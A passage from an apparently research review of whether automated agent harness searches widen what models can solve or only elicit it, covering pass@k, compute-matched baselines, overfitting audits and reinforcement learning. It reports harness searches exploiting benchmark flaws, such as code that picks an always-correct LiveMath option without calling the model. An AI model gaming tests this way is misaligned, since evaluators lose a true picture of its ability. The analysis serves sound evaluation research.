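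On LawBench, the small model with the new harness led the large model by 16.05 points at one attempt. The lead was gone by the eleventh attempt, and at 64 attempts the small model trailed by 4 points. That is a difference of four cases out of 100, which could easily be chance. But the small model also trailed on the other two tasks, and when the team repeated the whole search three times, all three new harnesses fell short of the large model's average at 64 attempts.

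The Symptom2Disease figures for 64 attempts mean very little, because random guessing would do as well as any of the three systems. With 22 possible diagnoses, it would find the right one within 64 attempts about 95 percent of the time. Guessing helps much less on LawBench and USPTO, where the answers are open-ended.

### Which LawBench cases changed

Coverage on LawBench rose only from 53 cases to 56. Of the 53 cases that the small model solved at least once in the original harness, it solved 49 in the new one and failed the other 4. It also solved 7 that it had never solved in the original. The 49 cases it solved in both account for 21.02 of the 25.14 points by which pass@1 rose. Most of the gain was therefore elicitation, since the model got the same cases right more often.

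The seven new cases, though, look like a real expansion of what the agent can solve. They added 4.64 points to pass@1, which means the agent now solved them in about 66 percent of attempts on average. It had failed all 64 attempts at each of them in the original harness, and luck can't explain a change that large.

USPTO also had seven newly solved tasks, but these added only 0.19 points to pass@1. The agent solved them in about 3 percent of attempts, or roughly twice in 64. Successes that rare can appear or disappear by chance, even when nothing has changed. If each of 100 tasks had a 1 percent chance of success per attempt in both harnesses, each harness would solve about 47 of them at least once in 64 attempts per task. About 25 tasks would look newly solved and another 25 newly lost. So a claim of expansion should include how often the new system solves the newly solved tasks, as well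 as how many there are.

Coverage also depends on how much the attempts differ. Kim and colleagues ran the classification models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output, so much of the variety had to come from the harness. For each attempt, the original harness drew new examples and the optimised one rebuilt its memory. When the team froze the memory, LawBench pass@64 fell from 56 to 53 percent, no better than the original harness, while pass@1 hardly changed. Chen, Tworek and colleagues had similarly found that an early programming model did best at temperature 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100. A harness tuned for a single attempt might therefore cover more tasks if it deliberately varied its approach.

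### Hard questions on HotpotQA and AppWorld

The other experiments used tasks in which the agent's actions affect what it sees next. The questions in HotpotQA, which Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia, usually require facts from two articles. In AppWorld, an average task takes about ten calls to the simulated apps and 50 lines of code, according to *ProST* (2025). In the main comparisons, each system had 128 attempts at every task.

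Across all the HotpotQA questions, an optimised harness sometimes raised coverage more than a larger model did. Qwen3-8B outperformed Qwen3-32B at one attempt with each of two optimised harnesses from separate searches, and with one of them it was still ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, GPT-OSS-20B with its own optimised harness solved 89.00 percent of the questions in 128 attempts, while GPT-OSS-120B with the original harness solved 85.33 percent.

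The results were worse on the questions and tasks the benchmarks label as hard. In the next table, the stronger system is Qwen3-32B for HotpotQA and GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort for AppWorld, where it is compared with the same model at medium effort.

| Hard tasks solved within 128 attempts | Original harness | Optimised harnesses | Stronger system, original harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.73% | 70.73–73.17% | 78.05% |
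| AppWorld | 82.54% | 88.89–92.06% | 92.06% |

The HotpotQA percentages are consistent with 41 hard questions, of which the original harness solved 29, the optimised harnesses 29 or 30, and the larger model 32. On these questions, the optimised harnesses added almost nothing to coverage, even though they raised pass@1. The gap to the larger model is only two or three questions, but it appeared repeatedly. In one search, all 40 harnesses scored below the larger model on hard questions at every number of attempts.

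The search may have neglected hard questions because most of its examples were easier, so the team ran it again with a larger share of hard ones. The new harness raised pass@1 on hard questions from 56.88 to 59.28 percent, almost level with the larger model's 59.51. At 128 attempts, it still solved 73.17 percent, the same as before. Allowing up to 12 searches per question instead of two did not help either. Average coverage over all questions was 87.22 percent with the looser limits and 87.78 percent with the tighter ones.

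This is good evidence that the search made success on hard questions more frequent without making more of them solvable. It is weaker evidence that no harness could make more of them solvable. Meta-Harness scored candidate harnesses on their performance in ordinary runs and did not reward them for solving previously unsolved questions. In one search, the harness with the best pass@1 was not the one with the best coverage. "Hard" is also a rough label, because Yang and colleagues applied it to questions that a 2018 model could not answer confidently. Comparing the models at an equal number of attempts favours Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many weights as Qwen3-8B and uses far more computation per attempt.

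On AppWorld, coverage of the hard tasks increased. The percentages correspond to 52 of 63 tasks with the original harness and 56 to 58 with the optimised ones, so the better of the two optimised harnesses must have made at least six tasks solvable that the agent had failed in all 128 attempts with the original.

That is expansion compared with the old system. But the strongest system on AppWorld has the same weights, and it also solved 58 hard tasks in the original harness when it reasoned for longer. They may not be exactly the same 58 tasks, but the weights were probably already good enough to solve most of the new ones, given either more reasoning or a better harness. A gain can therefore be expansion relative to one agent and elicitation relative to the model inside it.

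### The search that found George Litto

One HotpotQA question depended on who produced *Blow Out*, a 1981 thriller. The original harness searches Wikipedia, has the model summarise the results and write a second query, then searches once more. For this question, the second query just restated the question. None of the 128 runs retrieved the article about George Litto, the film's producer, and the agent reported that the producer was not mentioned.

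In the optimised harness, the second query used the name found in the first search. The agent found the article on Litto in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122. Only the choice of search queries had improved, while the weights, the search engine and the limit of two searches stayed the same.

The original harness, taken from *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), gave the model very little guidance. Its starting prompt for the second search was only an instruction to produce a query from the question and the first summary. GEPA's automatic method later rewrote this prompt for a different model, GPT-4.1 Mini, with instructions to look for the missing information and avoid paraphrasing the question. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the next query should name the region. Two separate attempts to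 improve the harness, using different models, thus produced much the same change, which suggests that it is a generally useful way to search and not a hint about one film.

The agent may have gained only access to a document rather than a new ability, since its ability to read had not changed. Once it had the article, it almost always gave the right answer, and it would probably have done so in the original harness if someone had pasted the article in. In this respect, the gain resembles what a model gains from being given the documentation for a software library that changed after its training.

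But the agent could have found the document with its search engine if it had typed the right words. It didn't because, in 128 attempts, it never successfully used one finding to decide what to look for next. Researchers normally count that ability as a skill.

Adding one sentence to the original prompt, telling the model to search for whatever is still missing, could show whether the skill is in the model or the harness. If the model then writes a good query, it could already search effectively, and the new harness elicited that ability. If it succeeds only when code in the harness builds the query, the harness is supplying the method. The result with GPT-4.1 Mini makes the first outcome more likely, because a change of wording was enough in that case.

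For the whole system, however, this was expansion. More attempts in the original harness would have been nearly useless, because each one repeated the same mistake. Kim and colleagues suggest that harnesses have more room to widen coverage when an agent can act and gather information. In classification, the model judges a fixed case, and the harness mainly changes how the case and the examples are presented. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) only partly supports this idea. It reports that evolving a harness beat simpler kinds of search on interactive games but did not beat simply making more attempts on Terminal-Bench, where agents also act and get feedback.

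### The same harness on new kinds of text

Kim and colleagues also moved the classification harness to three new datasets, with labelled examples from each. The datasets involved financial terms, emotions in online comments, and bank customers' requests. At 64 attempts, GPT-OSS-20B scored 6.00, 8.00 and 11.33 points lower on them, respectively, with the optimised harness than with the original.

With so many attempts, random guessing would do very well on the first two datasets. The results at four attempts are more informative, and there the optimised harness was already behind by about 3, 4 and 10 points. It had small leads on the financial terms and the emotions at one attempt, but both had disappeared by the second.

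Much of the failure on the banking requests came from how the harness's code chose prompts. If a dataset had at least 30 labels and their average length was fairly short, the code used a prompt that allowed several labels in one answer. This suited LawBench, where a defendant may face several charges. The banking dataset also has many short labels, but each request has exactly one correct label. When a customer asked for a new card and mentioned living in the United States, the agent answered with two labels, one for ordering a card and one for supported countries. Only the second was correct, so the whole answer was wrong.

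Here the same rule helped on one task and made correct answers less likely on another. The improvement on LawBench was real, but it was a gain in classifying texts like those in LawBench, not in text classification generally.

### Guesses, faulty tasks and rare successes

When k is large, pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. As long as the chance of success is above zero, pass@k approaches 100 percent as the number of attempts grows. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers. A model given 8,192 attempts at each problem answered every one correctly at least once.

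They propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a system solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the example with ten tasks, the old harness covers all ten at a threshold of 10 percent, and the new one covers six. At 50 percent, the old harness covers none and the new one still covers six. Reporting several thresholds shows both how many tasks a system can sometimes solve and how many it solves reliably. Pass@k combines these into one number, which gives more weight to tasks the system rarely solves as k grows.

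Researchers can also read the answers to check for lucky guesses. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning behind rare successes by hand in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which used the same test to study reinforcement learning. On one set of school mathematics problems, a model had solved 25 problems in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning. Guessing therefore explained little of the result there, but it may explain more on multiple-choice tests.

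Failure is just as hard to interpret. An agent that fails 128 times in a row could still have a low but nonzero success rate, in which case it may well succeed if it keeps trying. But if it makes the same mistake every time, as in the search for George Litto, even 1,000 attempts may not help. The two cases can often be distinguished by reading the traces, because scattered errors suggest a low success rate, while identical errors suggest that something in the harness is blocking the agent.

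The task may also be faulty. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, warns that when a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task is usually broken and the agent is not incapable. In one example, a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the grader looks in one particular place. A harness that happens to save the script there would take the agent from never solving the task to always solving it. This would count as perfect expansion under the pass@k test, although the agent could already write the script.

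### When the first attempt matters most

Coverage is useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle pick the best of k answers. With 100 attempts per problem, one of their programming models wrote at least one correct program for 77.5 percent of problems. When they submitted the program the model gave the highest average probability, without running the tests, 44.5 percent were correct. A programmer with good tests can get close to the higher figure, but a lawyer with 64 different predictions of the charges in a case has no such test. The lawyer would do better with the small model and its new harness, which is right on the first attempt 44 percent of the time, than with the large model, which is right 28 percent of the time.

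For users who need success every time, Anthropic recommends a separate measure, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time has about a 42 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row. In the ten-task example, the chance of solving a randomly chosen task three times in a row is less than 1 percent with the old harness and about 44 percent with the new one. For a company that answers customers automatically, the new harness is far better, even though it can never solve four of the tasks.

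Developers can also make the opposite trade. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how training a model to raise its pass@k can lower its pass@1. That loss may be acceptable to someone who collects successful runs to train the next model, because the next model learns more from one correct solution to a task the agent had never solved than from another hundred solutions to a task it already solves reliably.

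## How much of the gain is overfitting or extra computation

A harness can raise an agent's score without making the agent better at tasks in general. It may overfit by storing answers or habits specific to one benchmark, or it may use more computation on each task, for example by making more attempts. Several experiments in 2026 measured how much each contributes to the gain from automatic harness search.

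### Splitting a gain into three parts

Ding and colleagues' method, Harness-Delta Attribution, compares an original harness, H₀, with the harness a search produced from it, Ĥ, using the same model for both. The gain to explain is S(Ĥ) − S(H₀), where S(H) is the score of harness H on the tasks used in the search. When this gain is statistically significant, an AI agent builds two more harnesses for comparison, and a person reviews its choices.

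The compute-matched baseline, H_scale, is the original harness, H₀, given about as much computation as the evolved one uses. If the evolved harness makes ten times as many model calls per task, the baseline might run the original harness ten times and take a majority vote. If the evolved harness uses no more computation than the original, the baseline is H₀ itself.

The neutralised harness, H_neutral, is the evolved harness with its benchmark-specific shortcuts switched off and everything else left in place. The agent searches the code, prompts and traces for shortcuts such as constant answers, lookup tables and thresholds fitted to the benchmark's statistics. The three parts of the gain are then

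T = S(H_scale) − S(H₀), the part due to extra computation,

O = S(Ĥ) − S(H_neutral), the part due to overfitting, and

G = S(H_neutral) − S(H_scale), the remainder.

The middle terms cancel when the three are added, so T + O + G equals the whole gain.

One search improved a harness for Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 48 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, raising the score by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks. Ding and colleagues attribute 3 of those tasks (23 percent) to overfitting, 3 (23 percent) to extra computation and the remaining 7 (54 percent) to neither.

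The overfitting came from a warning that a patch was too large, which appeared once the model had added 12 lines or deleted 8. The search derived these thresholds from successful and failed runs on the same tasks, where most correct fixes were short. The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the original, so the team matched this by giving the original harness three attempts at each task instead of two. The rest of the gain came from changes such as alerting the model when a command had failed to edit a file, which should help with almost any repair.

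The patch warning also shows how much the method depends on judgement. Keeping repairs small is ordinary programming advice, and a harness that gave only that advice would probably count as a general improvement. The exact thresholds are more suspicious, because they could discourage a correct but long repair.

### An average that depends on the benchmark

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method and found significant gains in 21. On average, overfitting explained 54 percent of the gain in those 21 and extra computation explained 14 percent, leaving 32 percent that neither explained. The averages for individual benchmarks are very different from these overall figures.

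| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (varied creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The overall figure of 54 percent is high because 13 of the 21 settings use ALFWorld or LiveMath, both of which have patterns that a search can easily exploit. On SWE-bench alone, the average would be about 5 percent. So 54 percent is not a good estimate of overfitting in harness search generally.

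LiveMath has a simple flaw. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option is that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved, and this option is always the right answer. All three search methods found the pattern. One wrote code to select the option without calling the model, another made it the default in a written skill, and the third added an instruction to the prompt.

On CREATE, the score rises when a model gives more good and varied answers to the same question. A search produced a harness for Claude Haiku 4.5 that made 20 calls per question, but the original harness recovered 49 percent of the gain when given the same amount of computation. For a Qwen model, the original harness with matched computation did better than the one produced by search. A third search method, which could edit only a written skill and was limited to one call per question, produced no significant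 gain on CREATE.

### Overfitting that held-out tasks miss

Researchers usually check for overfitting by testing a harness on held-out tasks. This works badly when those tasks share a flaw with the tasks used to develop the harness. The suspicious LiveMath option also appears in 53 of the 124 test questions, and it is right in all 53. With its evolved harness, a model with 0.8 billion weights answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71. Someone who saw only the held-out score of 75 correct answers, or 60 percent, would think it was reasonably good at math.

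ALFWorld is a harder case. The harness that never calls its model succeeded in 93.3 percent of held-out games. Some of these games took place in a kind of room that the search had never used. Others involved new kinds of task, such as cooling an object, yet the harness included a recipe for cooling. Ding and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the harness, had learned about the benchmark in training and put that knowledge into the code.

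This can be called overfitting even though the program completes new games, because it relies on fixed phrases and the simulator's own rules, and a small change in wording could break it. It would still be an excellent solution for someone who only wanted to win at ALFWorld. The gain is better described as knowledge that Opus 4.8 put into a program for one simulator.

### Why the remainder is only an upper bound

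The remainder, G, is whatever the other two measurements don't explain. The audit can switch off only the shortcuts it finds and can separate from the rest of the harness. Any other overfitting stays in H_neutral and counts towards G. Ding and colleagues therefore treat O as a lower bound on overfitting and G as an upper bound on general improvement.

The paper's own results show that the difference matters. In three SWE-bench settings, the method attributed the whole gain to the remainder, but two of the three harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

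Part of the remainder may also be luck. A search tries many harnesses and keeps the one with the highest score, which often owes some of that score to luck. Suppose 20 harnesses are equally good and each has an even chance of solving each of 48 tasks. They will solve 24 on average, but the highest-scoring one will solve about 30, an apparent gain of 13 percentage points. The effect is smaller, but still present, when most tasks are reliably easy or reliably hard.

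Choosing the harness on a separate validation set helps only somewhat. When Ding and colleagues tried this in 16 settings, it raised the held-out score in 10 and lowered it in 6. In 14 of the 16, the held-out gain was still smaller than the apparent gain from the search. The size of the selection set matters a great deal. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, cite an experiment by Hu and Tang in which improvement loops that selected on 16 items ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their held-out accuracy, while the difference was far smaller with 256 items. The Self-Harness experiment described earlier chose its edits partly by their scores on only 21 tasks, so its gain on those tasks probably includes a good deal of this inflation.

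### Repeated sampling on Terminal-Bench

A more direct way to test a harness search is to compare it with a simpler method given the same budget. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, makes this comparison on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. It gives each method five rounds or attempts and averages the results over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

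In the first comparison the agents had no access to the tests that grade each task. In the second they did, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, any of five |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Repeated sampling: five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Revising the same solution | 69.3% | 87.1% |
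| Evolving one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Rewriting the harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, having the model pick the best of its own five attempts beat harness evolution by almost five points. The evolved harness did slightly worse than the original, and much worse with GPT-5.4, which fell from 75.3 to 69.7 percent. With tests, evolution helped, but both of the simpler methods that left the harness unchanged helped more.

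The comparison is a little unfair to harness evolution, because a good harness can be reused without repeating the search, while repeated sampling requires five attempts on every new task. The team therefore also ran a search on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose a harness, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 percent both before and after. With only 34 test tasks, the experiment could have missed a real gain of a few points, but it showed no sign of an improvement large enough to justify the search.

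The team suggests that a better harness can improve results on Terminal-Bench only a little. A command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve, so the remaining failures may come mostly from the model.

### Gains that repeated attempts don't explain

The same team got the opposite result on long games. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, they compared an agent that kept revising its play in a fixed harness with one that could also rewrite its memory, skills and tools as it played. Each agent had 2,000 moves. Rewriting the harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2 percent.

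Opus 4.8 scored 59.3 percent with memory alone, so more than half of its gain came from the skills and tools. The agents wrote small programs for jobs such as comparing one grid with the next and marking routes. On one game, TR87, Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100 percent. Rewriting the harness also raised scores on five longer simulation games, where each agent had 12 hours, but only by about 4 to 6 points on average.

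In these experiments, the agent adapts its harness to the game it is playing, and the team did not test whether the finished harness would help with a different game. The results are good evidence that a fixed model can do much more when it builds its own tools for an unfamiliar problem, but they provide no evidence that harness search produces better general-purpose harnesses. Agents that make the same number of moves may also use different amounts of computation, since thinking doesn't count as a move.

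*TTHE* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports another gain that more attempts would probably not have produced. An agent answered a selection of questions from the BIRD benchmark by writing database queries. It then rewrote its harness after studying its own runs on those questions, without seeing the correct answers. The original harness answered 12.7 percent correctly. Running it ten times and taking the most common result raised this to 16.0 percent, while the rewritten harness reached 48.7 percent.

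This comparison didn't use equal computation, because the search also had to run several candidate harnesses and the agents that rewrote them. But ten runs with voting gained only 3.3 points, so it seems very unlikely that more votes would have closed a gap of more than 30 points. Voting can't correct a mistake that a model makes nearly every time. Harnesses that DeepSeek's model evolved also helped two other models on the same questions.

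### Two revisions of a self-built harness

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested whether harness improvements carry over from some ARC-AGI-3 games to others. Each model wrote a harness almost from scratch, played five development games with it, and revised it twice after studying the results. It used none of the other 20 public games when making revisions. The study ran three versions of each of 27 harnesses on all 25 games, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

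Before any revision, the harnesses scored about the same on both sets, 26.1 on the development games and 24.5 on the held-out ones. After two revisions, the development score rose by 8.42 points and the held-out score by 2.80. The 95 percent interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be zero or slightly negative. It could also be a useful gain that the study was too small to confirm, since it could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more.

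The difference between the two gains, 5.62 points, is better established, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77. The gain on the development games was three times the gain on the others, so judging the revisions by the development games alone would have overstated the improvement. Extra computation can't easily explain the small average gain that remained, since the average cost per game fell by $2.72.

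The average also combines large gains and large losses. Fifteen harnesses improved on the held-out games and twelve got worse. When the researchers re-evaluated three harnesses, one again showed a large gain and another a large loss, so these changes were not just noise. One revision changed how the agent used its memory and its budget of moves, which raised the held-out score from 29 to 54 at about the same cost. In another revision, the model cut the cost from $31 to $7 per game, and the score fell from 44 to 22.

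The models could have kept the old version of a harness, but none ever did. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated that choosing whichever version scored best on the development games would have produced a held-out gain of 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. Under this rule, 5 harnesses would have got worse instead of 12. They thought of the rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a new test. Still, the calculation suggests that the models were better at producing revisions than at deciding which ones to keep.

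### Answers that the grader could not read

A harness can also raise a score by letting the model finish its answer, as with the formatting fixes discussed at the start. Xu and Chen's studies began with such a case. A search around a small model trained on the biology of ageing had found a "rescue" in which, if the model used up nearly all its tokens while reasoning, the harness prompted it again with reasoning switched off. The gain persisted on new questions. But an audit found that the starting harness had produced no readable answer to any of 556 questions, because it cut the model off too early. Switching reasoning off from the beginning, which the search had never tried, worked about as well and used less than half as many tokens.

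The audit also found that the software had been sending the model the correct answer along with each question. Repeating the experiment hadn't revealed this, because every repetition used the same software.

Xu and Chen then ran further studies, fixing the hypotheses and most of the analysis in advance. They split the gain from switching reasoning off into three parts, according to whether the grader could read only the new answer, both answers or only the old one. For one model on school mathematics problems, the parts were +19.7, −3.6 and −5.3 points, for a total of +10.8. The whole gain came from answers that had been unreadable before, and the model was slightly less accurate on questions where both answers were readable. In the first two studies, newly readable answers were the main source of the gain in 7 of 12 combinations of model and test.

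This problem also affects comparisons between finished products. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that with one Qwen model, the harness OpenCode trailed two others by 8 to 9 points on programming tasks. The deficit coincided with replies being cut off at the output length limit. OpenCode does not continue such replies.

A large gain in accuracy can be misleading. A search over prompts raised the accuracy of the larger model, Qwen3-14B, on the ageing questions from 20 to about 54 percent, but giving a fixed answer without reading the question would also have scored 54 percent. On questions about whether a person would survive ten years, the two new harnesses answered "yes" at least 94 percent of the time, so they had mostly learned which answer was common.

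The same kind of search produced a real improvement on another test, in which the model classifies sentences of financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Four searches, two for each of two small models, raised accuracy on unseen sentences from 62 or 64 percent to between 74 and 78 percent. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 58 percent. The searches changed only the wording of the prompt, and each answer still took one call to the model, so extra attempts can't explain the gain.

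### Should extra computation be discounted?

It makes sense to subtract the effect of extra computation when judging a new harness, because if running the old harness five times works just as well, the search has found nothing that a larger budget wouldn't have provided. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues that counting proposals is not enough to measure that budget, because one proposal can use far more tokens than one independent attempt.

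Some gains from extra attempts also depend on knowledge that a user wouldn't have. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran every game once. If a game scored below 80, they ran it again with either a different model or the same model set to reason longer, and kept the higher score. The rule is clear and openly stated, but it requires seeing the benchmark's score before deciding whether to try again, and an agent doing ordinary work often has no comparable score to check.

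But the extra successes are still real to the user. A company that gets its software repaired on the third attempt has a working repair. Models now reason at length before they answer, which is also test-time compute, and hardly anyone thinks a correct answer counts for less because the model reasoned longer. A harness may also use extra computation selectively, for example by retrying only after a test fails. This selectivity is a contribution of the harness's design, even if total computation increases.

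Suppose a company's original harness solves 40 of 100 tasks at $1 per task, and the evolved one solves 60 at $5 per task. The 20 extra solutions cost $400, or $20 each, so the new harness is worth using if a solved task is worth more than $20 to the company. But if repeated runs of the original harness also solve 60 tasks, at $3 per task, the company would save $200 by using those instead. The company therefore needs the compute-matched comparison to choose a method, and the full score to know how many tasks it will get solved for its money.

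Extra computation should count towards what the system can do at a stated price, but not as an improvement in the harness's design. Overfitting should be treated much more harshly, because a memorised answer option is useless on a test without that option, whatever the budget. ARC Prize publishes the cost beside each score, as Lehmann and Vahdati do for their harnesses, which lets readers compare systems without having to subtract the gain from extra computation. Reporting scores at several budgets would be better still, since a harness that wins at $1 per task may lose at $10.

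## Whether changing the weights adds more than changing the harness

Training can make a model more reliable at tasks it could already do, or teach it to put its answers in the right format. So even if intelligence is what the weights store, it doesn't follow that training adds ability while a better harness only makes use of it. Researchers have tested trained models by giving them many attempts at each task. Others later applied the same test to harnesses, and the results look surprisingly similar.

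### Reinforcement learning on maths and code

Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A popular method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

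Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the model gets 2 of 8 attempts right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

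GRPO therefore has to start from problems the model already solves occasionally. Yue and colleagues tested whether training lets models solve problems beyond these by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when allowed more, typically within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

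In a controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training almost tripled the success rate on the first attempt, but by the end of training the model could solve about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than the untrained model. This loss may not be inevitable, since three of the five other training algorithms the team tried finished at 69.2 to 69.7 percent within 256 attempts, level with the untrained model. None of the six algorithms noticeably increased the number of problems the model could solve, so there is stronger evidence that training failed to raise that number than that training lowered it.

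Some of the gain on the first attempt may have come from better formatting. The team gave the untrained models no worked examples, and the models often formatted their answers badly. On MATH500, an easier test, 150 steps of GRPO raised first-attempt success from 34.5 to 74.4 percent, although the untrained model already solved 96.2 percent of the problems within 256 attempts. A better prompt might have achieved part of that improvement without training.

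The team also looked for solutions that were new to the model. A trained model with 7 billion weights solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its untrained version solved those 19 and four more. For two of the problems, the untrained model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself.

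Distillation, another way of changing the weights, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. It means training a model on solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek produced this way solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. The new methods came from the stronger model, much as a harness written by a stronger model can supply a method that a weaker one lacks. Whether an improvement adds something new may depend more on its source than on whether developers store it in the weights or in the harness.

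### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses may have affected the AIME results, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have about a 64 percent chance of finding the right answer to a given problem within 1,024 attempts. Models guess better than that, so lucky guesses could hide a large difference in reasoning ability.

Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025). They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning. A smaller model judged each solution several times, and the team checked some of its judgements by hand.

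The untrained model caught up when only the answers counted, as Yue and colleagues had found, but when the reasoning counted too, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the untrained model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. The advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and there was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva includes many physics problems and free-form answers, while DAPO-Qwen-32B had trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

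They also give a theoretical reason why rewarding right answers can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. If α is greater than β, sound reasoning earns an above-average reward, so GRPO makes it more common. For example, if α is 0.9, β is 0.3 and 20 percent of attempts use sound reasoning, the average reward is 0.42. Sound attempts earn 0.48 more than that on average, and flawed ones 0.12 less.

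The theorem explains how sound reasoning becomes more frequent, but not how a model could acquire reasoning it never produced. If none of the model's attempts are sound, training has nothing to reinforce. The theorem therefore fits elicitation at least as well as expansion.

Lucky guesses also can't explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests. They read the solutions to the AIME problems that the untrained 7-billion-weight model rarely solved and, excluding one unclear case, found a correct line of reasoning for five of six problems. The two studies used different trained models and few difficult problems, and Wen and colleagues relied on a fallible judge. There is reasonably good evidence that reinforcement learning produced new reasoning on AIME 2025, but not that it does so in general.

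### Training at the edge of a model's ability

This debate is difficult partly because outsiders don't know exactly what data companies trained their models on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models (100 million weights) from scratch. They generated arithmetic word problems with a known number of steps and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

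The team first trained the models on problems with 2 to 10 steps, then applied reinforcement learning with problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 steps, reinforcement learning raised success on the first attempt but never raised coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. On longer problems, coverage rose consistently, by up to 42 percentage points, when the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 steps. These were difficult, but the model could solve some of them within 128 attempts before reinforcement learning. Training on problems that were already familiar or far too hard worked much less well.

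The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 steps, which the untrained model almost never solved. Greater reliability on each step can produce this effect. Suppose a model gets each step right 70 percent of the time. It will complete 20 steps without an error about once in 1,250 attempts, so it would usually fail all 128 attempts in a test. If training on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 95 percent, it will solve the 20-step problem on 36 percent of first attempts. The test would then count the problem as newly solvable, although training only made each step more reliable.

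A second experiment changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. The models had practised long problems in one setting but had seen only two-step problems, if any, in the other. When the second setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the original training data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the longer methods to it. When it made up 1 percent, the models learned to solve problems of up to 20 steps there.

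These results explain much of the earlier disagreement. Reinforcement learning can help a model solve new problems if the model has the basic skills and practises on tasks it occasionally solves, but it adds few new solutions on tasks that the model's original training covered well. The models were tiny and the problems artificial, so the 1 percent figure may not apply to large models. The general pattern probably does, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it always fails.

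Research on reinforcement learning has found that the gains tend to go to tasks where a model already has some success. Harness improvement seems to follow a similar pattern, and *Elicitation or Expansion?* compares its results with that finding.

### Training an agent to search

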